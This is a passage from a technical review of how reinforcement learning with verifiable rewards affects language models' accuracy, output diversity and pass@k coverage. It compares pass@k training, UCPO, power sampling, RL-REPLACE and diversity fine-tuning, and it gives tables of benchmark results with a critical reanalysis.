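Chen, Qin and colleagues first tried a simpler method, which splits the sampled responses into separate groups of k and gives every response the highest reward in its group. A wrong response can then receive the reward earned by a correct one in the same group. Forming groups by repeated random draws from the same responses gave similar results with a quarter as many sampled responses. Their final version calculates the exact average over all possible groups and divides by the standard deviation of the group rewards, as GRPO does for single responses.

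For eight responses and k = 4, a correct response receives:

| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO | Walder and Karkhanis | Chen, Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

The scales differ, so values can be compared only within a column. Under GRPO, the value for a lone correct response is 2.65 times the value for each of four correct responses. Under the two pass@k methods, it is more than eight times as large. With six or more correct responses, neither pass@k method updates the model.

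Like GRPO, these methods learn nothing from a group in which no response is correct. At p = 0.01, the weight in the formula is near its maximum, but 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response. In the other 8%, the update is large and depends on a single lucky sample.

Group size also limits the choice of k. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when the group size n is smaller than k, so a run with groups of eight can't target pass@256 directly. Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method from Chen, Zheng and colleagues, avoids this limit, but only by assuming in advance how likely each value of p is.

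### What best-of-n training achieved

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B for different values of k and tested them on MATH. The results, in per cent, show a trade-off:

| Trained for | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@8 | Gemma, pass@16 | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@8 | Llama, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| k = 4 | 21.3 | 41.7 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
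| k = 8 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 | 48.6 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

Training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 raised pass@16 by 5 to 6 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 2.5. An entropy bonus raised pass@16 by only 1.4 points and lowered pass@1 about as much as training for k = 8 did. Walder and Karkhanis also report that gradually changing k during training improved both measures, and that pass@k training made progress on difficult problems where ordinary training had stalled.

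Differences of a point or less are uncertain because the reported error is 0.6 to 0.7 points. On a fixed set of problems, each additional sample should raise coverage by less than the one before, but for Llama trained with k = 1, the second sample added 0.7 points and the third and fourth added about 0.9 each. The reported error is enough to explain this.

Chen, Qin and colleagues report that pass@k training steadily raised pass@k without harming pass@1. In their runs, ordinary training improved pass@1 early and then stalled. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved more in later training if it had pass@k training first, and eventually scored above GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 on a set of puzzles. If that result generalizes, a developer could use pass@k training as an intermediate stage and recover single-sample accuracy afterwards.

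Bagirov and colleagues tested max@k training with the same model, problems and graded reward as in their comparison with a strict reward. Like many training runs, theirs used each batch of samples for several updates, so the later updates relied on samples from a slightly outdated policy. Their method corrects for this. If an update has made a program 2% more likely, every set that includes it becomes about 2% more likely too, and the method adjusts the weight of the set accordingly. Each cell gives the average share of tests passed by one program, then the expected best share among 128, in per cent:

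| Training | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 / 71.0 | 26.6 / 59.8 | 6.1 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 61.9 |
| Walder and Karkhanis's estimator | 38.5 / 64.7 | 33.3 / 53.0 | 7.2 / 20.0 | 12.5 / 48.4 |
| Same objective, with GRPO's normalisation | 38.9 / 69.3 | 33.8 / 57.9 | 7.8 / 22.9 | 16.0 / 67.3 |
| Corrected for reused samples | 37.0 / 71.8 | 33.8 / 61.6 | 8.0 / 25.5 | 14.6 / 71.0 |

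The corrected method raised both figures on all four benchmarks. On CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, its best-of-128 results were 3 points above those of ordinary GRPO after the same single pass through the data. But they were only 0.8 and 1.8 points above the starting model's, so the method mostly prevented the loss seen with ordinary GRPO. The larger gain on MBPP is hard to interpret because its problems are short and easy, and a starting average of 7% suggests that the model often failed to read its input or print its output in the required form.

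Walder and Karkhanis's estimator was meant to improve best-of-n success, but it raised the average share and lowered the best of 128 below the starting model's on every benchmark. It assumes fresh samples, which may explain part of this. However, the version with GRPO's normalisation did much better with the same objective and the same reused samples. The right objective therefore doesn't guarantee better coverage if the updates are noisy or poorly scaled.

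### Both kinds of reward on the same models

Lochab and colleagues compared UCPO with pass@k training in the form proposed by Chen, Qin and colleagues. They also included F-GRPO, which simply reduces the size of updates on problems with high success rates. All the runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems and no KL penalty. The table gives pass@1, then pass@64, averaged over five test sets, in per cent:

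| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8 / 74.8 | 47.4 / 79.7 | 34.1 / 68.4 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1 / 77.9 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 28.8 / 71.1 |
| F-GRPO | 39.1 / 77.4 | 46.7 / 81.2 | 31.8 / 71.6 |
| UCPO | 39.7 / 78.3 | 47.6 / 83.3 | 33.9 / 73.2 |

In one test, pass@k training lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points, which conflicts with the claim that it does no harm. The test is one of the few run by people who didn't propose the method being tested, though they were comparing it with their own. The starting model may also affect the result, because Chen, Qin and colleagues describe applying pass@k training to a model that had already gone through ordinary training.

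UCPO had the highest average pass@64 on all three models, 3.5 to 4.8 points above GRPO's. Most of that lead comes from small test sets. On AIME 2024, its ten-point lead with the larger distilled model amounts to three problems. On MATH and OlympiadBench, which are much larger, the difference from GRPO ranged from −0.4 to +2.5 points. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so UCPO may have extended coverage or just lost less of it than GRPO did.

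Pass@k training and F-GRPO raised coverage but barely changed the variety of mathematical expressions among correct solutions (0.187 and 0.184, compared with 0.182 for GRPO). Both methods mainly change how much training each problem receives. UCPO, which changes how correct responses to the same problem share the reinforcement, was the only one of the three that clearly increased this variety.

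## Does losing diversity cause the loss of coverage?

Losing diversity can reduce coverage, but only when the model stops using approaches it needed to solve some of the problems. Coverage need not fall when the model loses only varied wrong answers or alternative solutions to problems it still solves. Experiments that narrow or widen the range of a model's outputs without any reward support this, but none of them measures how much of the coverage lost in training with verifiable rewards is due to narrowing.

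Suppose a model uses algebra in half of its attempts and geometry in the other half. On half of the problems, algebra works 20% of the time and geometry never does. On the rest, geometry works 20% of the time and algebra never does. The success probability p is then 0.1 on every problem, and coverage with 16 attempts is 81%. If the model switches to algebra alone, p rises to 0.2 on half of the problems and falls to 0 on the rest. Average accuracy is still 10%, but coverage drops to 49%. Coverage depends only on p for each problem, so losing diversity lowers coverage here by changing p.

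### How much of the lost diversity was wrong answers?

Karouzos and colleagues checked how much of Olmo 3's loss of diversity also appeared among its correct responses. This let them separate genuine narrowing from the removal of errors.

The shares they report don't all match the embedding distances they publish. On MBPP, the distance among all programs fell by 0.222 between the pretrained model and the final Instruct model. Among correct programs it fell by 0.138, which is 62% of the total rather than the reported 38%. The remaining 38% is the part due to errors, so the paper may have swapped the two. The table compares the reported shares of genuine narrowing with shares calculated in this way:

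| Task | Reported | Calculated, Think | Calculated, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| HumanEval (short functions) | under 10% | – | 10% |

By this calculation, most of the lost diversity was genuine narrowing on every task except HumanEval, where the figure is least reliable. The paper gives two accuracies for the pretrained model on HumanEval, 1.6% and 18%. At either accuracy, the model solved few problems often enough for its correct programs to be compared. Those were probably the easiest problems, where programs vary least. The trained models' averages include many harder problems, where programs vary more, and this could hide some narrowing.

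These losses also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

### Does variety among correct answers help repeated sampling?

Karouzos and colleagues argue that diversity among correct answers determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling. On GSM8K, a majority vote among 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 points and the final Think model's by only 0.4. But the Think model was already right 93% of the time, so it could have gained at most 7 points.

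Comparing models with equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning switched off and the model trained directly on a mathematics reward were both right about 49% of the time. The mathematics model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model gained 7.

That diversity can't have produced the larger gain, because voting depends only on the final answers, not on how the model reached them. Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one but not the only one. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves five-sixths of them with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest. Both have an accuracy of 50%. Voting leaves the first model at 50% and can bring the second close to 83%, even if each model always words its correct solution to a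 problem the same way. The mathematics model's coverage with 16 attempts was also higher, at 79.2% against 68.2%, so its successes were probably spread over more problems.

On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that narrowing amplifies the error when the most common answer is wrong. However, voting lowered accuracy less for the much narrower final Instruct model (from 8.1% to 8.0%) than for the pretrained model (from 10.0% to 8.6%).

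The ranking of two models also reverses on HumanEval as the number of attempts increases. The Think model solved 87.7% of the problems with one attempt, and the Instruct model solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the Instruct model led by four problems, 98.2% to 95.7%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the Think model producing identical solutions, but which model was less varied depends on the measure. The Think model was more varied by embedding distance among all programs (0.117 against 0.093), while the Instruct model was more varied by the structure of correct programs (0.593 against 0.531).

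Diversity and coverage can move in opposite directions. On CRUXEval, preference training cut the Instruct model's diversity, measured by embedding distance, from 0.218 to 0.068. Its coverage with 16 attempts still rose from 73.6% to 84.5%, while its accuracy hardly changed, from 32.4% to 32.9%. However, these comparisons can't show the effect of changing diversity alone.

### Narrowing a model without a reward

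Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, changed how the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base generates text, without training it further. One of their methods, power sampling, works like a low temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. It raises each response's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results. The sampler can only approximate this, because there are too many possible responses to list.

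On MATH-500, power sampling raised single-sample accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, but the number of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 408 to 400. Ten problems were solved only with ordinary sampling and two only with power sampling. If neither method had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Sharpening alone therefore produced, on a small scale, the higher accuracy and lower coverage seen after training on verifiable rewards.

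Other changes affected only the start of each response. The trained version of the model almost always begins with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues forced the pretrained model to begin with the same word. In a further test, they also made it choose the likeliest token at each step for the first 100 tokens, so that all 16 attempts at a problem began identically. They used 120 problems from four years of the AIME competition:

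| Pretrained model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Begins with "Alright", then identical text | 10.8% | 26.7% |

Making every response start with the same word removed some variety, but accuracy and coverage both rose. Making every response start with the same, much longer opening left accuracy close to its original level and lowered coverage by four problems. We would expect this drop from the algebra example if an opening commits the model to one approach. However, four problems is a small difference, and the pretrained model's accuracy varied between 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated tests.

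### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

The main experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* combined the pretrained model with a version trained by GRPO on a reward for correct final answers. The combined method, called RL-REPLACE, gives both models the same text at every step and compares their most likely next tokens. If these differ, it uses the trained model's token; otherwise, it samples one from the pretrained model. Only about 4% of the tokens come from the trained model.

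The mixture in the table is a control that combines whole responses instead. For each attempt, it uses the trained model with probability 0.92 and the pretrained model otherwise, which gives it almost the same single-sample accuracy as RL-REPLACE:

| Method | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 4B, pass@256 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
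| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| RL-REPLACE | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |
| Mixture | 19.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% | – | – | – |

RL-REPLACE kept 92% of training's accuracy gain on the 4-billion-parameter model and 86% on the 8-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, its pass@256 was 6.1 points higher than the trained model's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. It led the mixture by nearly the same amount and the pretrained model by 5.9 points, but the confidence interval for its lead over the pretrained model includes zero. The larger model shows the same pattern, though Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for it.

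About 20 of the 256 attempts in the mixture came from the pretrained model, but the mixture's coverage was no better than the trained model's. This rules out the simple explanation that occasional complete attempts by the pretrained model are enough to raise coverage.

RL-REPLACE also produced more varied responses than the trained model. For the smaller model, 16 RL-REPLACE responses had an average of 9.7 different openings, defined as the first 300 characters, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the pretrained one. The average numbers of different final answers were 8.8 for RL-REPLACE, 8.0 for the trained model and 9.4 for the pretrained one. Most of those answers were wrong, and an AIME problem has only one correct answer, so these counts are a poor measure of how many methods led to the correct answer.

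Even where the two models agree on the most likely token, they can differ in how much probability they give the alternatives. RL-REPLACE uses the pretrained model's probabilities at those points, so it is a fairly close test of whether the trained model's extra confidence reduces its coverage. But the models may also favor different alternatives, and RL-REPLACE always takes the most likely token where the models disagree. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that the loss of diversity caused the difference in coverage.

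The result does show that accuracy can rise without the full loss of coverage. RL-REPLACE is less attractive as a practical method because it runs two models for every token. Doubling the smaller trained model's attempts from 128 to 256 raised its coverage by 4.3 points. If another doubling added as much, the trained model would close about 70% of the gap with roughly the same computation as RL-REPLACE.

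### Widening a model without a reward

Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, made a model's programs more varied by training it on its own output. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model. For each problem, they had the model write five programs in sequence, each time showing it its earlier attempts and asking for a different solution. They then fine-tuned the model to write each program given only the problem. They used no reward and kept incorrect programs in the training data.

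A control model went through the same fine-tuning on five programs written independently. The table gives results on three sets of programming problems. Structural difference is the number of edits needed to turn one correct program's syntax tree into another's, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

| Measure | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 75.7% → 73.5% | 66.5% → 64.8% | 35.7% → 29.3% |
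| pass@100 | 85.1% → 96.0% | 74.9% → 87.4% | 50.7% → 63.2% |
| Change in pass@100, control | +0.7 points | +1.8 points | −3.4 points |
| Structural difference | 0.07 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.31 |
| Structural difference, control | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Coverage rose by more than ten points on all three sets. The control shows that fine-tuning on the model's own programs wasn't enough to cause the rise. With 200 attempts per problem, the new model solved 244 problems that the original never solved, and failed on 37 that the original solved at least once.

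Single-sample accuracy fell slightly on two sets and considerably on DS-1000, a data science benchmark. Shorter sequences reduced the drop. In a separate test with only two programs per problem, pass@100 still rose by 8 to 10 points. Single-sample accuracy did not clearly change on HumanEval+ or MBPP+, but it fell by 4.6 points on DS-1000.

Better training examples probably don't explain the gain. In longer sequences of twenty programs, 79% of the first programs passed all tests, compared with 62% of the last. Memorising the test problems doesn't explain the gain either. When Fithian and colleagues trained on half of each set and tested on the other half, coverage rose by 7 to 17 points.

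This is the strongest evidence that greater variety can raise coverage, because the treated and control models differed mainly in how the training programs were generated. Coverage must have risen because the model began to try programs that worked on problems where its usual ones failed. Structural differences among correct programs didn't directly lead to new problems being solved, but the training probably increased both kinds of variety.

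Across nine models, those with the least structural variety tended to gain the most coverage, and this variety accounted for 65% of the differences in gain. Some models that were already varied lost coverage. More variety doesn't always help, because a model can spread its attempts over programs that don't work. The nine models were tested only on HumanEval+, and the method hasn't been tested outside programming.

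The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Its starting model had already gone through post-training, and Fithian and colleagues didn't measure how much coverage that had removed.

### What a higher temperature can recover

Sampling at a higher temperature can bring back approaches that still have some probability under the model, but it also makes mistakes more likely. An approach whose probability is almost zero may still be too rare to appear.

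On HumanEval+, Fithian and colleagues sampled the original model at 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. Coverage with 100 attempts peaked at 91.0% at a temperature of 2.6, then fell steeply near 3.0. At the peak, raising the temperature had recovered about 54% of the fine-tuned model's gains in both coverage and structural difference, although their heading describes temperature as recovering coverage but not structure. The fine-tuned model's remaining five-point lead in coverage isn't statistically clear.

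Raising the sampling temperature above 0.6 didn't help the smaller trained model in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Its pass@256 on AIME was 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The drop from 0.6 to 0.8 is fewer than three problems, so it is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign that a higher temperature recovers the six points gained by RL-REPLACE.

Response length may explain why the results differ. The trained model's AIME responses averaged about 6,500 tokens. If each token has a 0.01% chance of introducing a fatal error, only 52% of responses that long avoid one, compared with 98% of 200-token programs. At that length, a small rise in the per-token error rate could cancel the benefit of trying more approaches.

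Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes to sampling alone can't undo the loss of diversity in Olmo 3. Their temperature test doesn't establish this, because it covered only the pretrained model. Lowering that model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 reduced its average embedding distance by 11%, much less than the 62% lost in the Think line's supervised stage. The choice of temperature is therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between models, but the test doesn't show how a higher temperature would affect the trained ones.

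### What this means for training on a reward

Narrowing a model's outputs can reduce coverage. This follows from the arithmetic and fits the experiments with power sampling and varied programs. But not every loss of diversity reduces coverage, as the CRUXEval results show. Coverage can also rise without correct solutions becoming more varied, as Lochab and colleagues found with pass@k training.

It is plausible, but not proven, that narrowing causes most of the coverage loss under verifiable rewards. It would explain why Song and colleagues found fewer different answers on problems that their models had not yet solved. Coverage might instead fall because trained models write longer responses, which could run into the length limit on hard problems. RL-REPLACE makes this explanation less likely, because its responses were almost as long as the trained model's and still covered more problems.

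A more direct test would train several models with the same reward, preserve different amounts of variety in each, and compare them at equal accuracy. It would also need to track p on each problem, to see whether the problems a model could no longer solve were those whose successful methods had disappeared.
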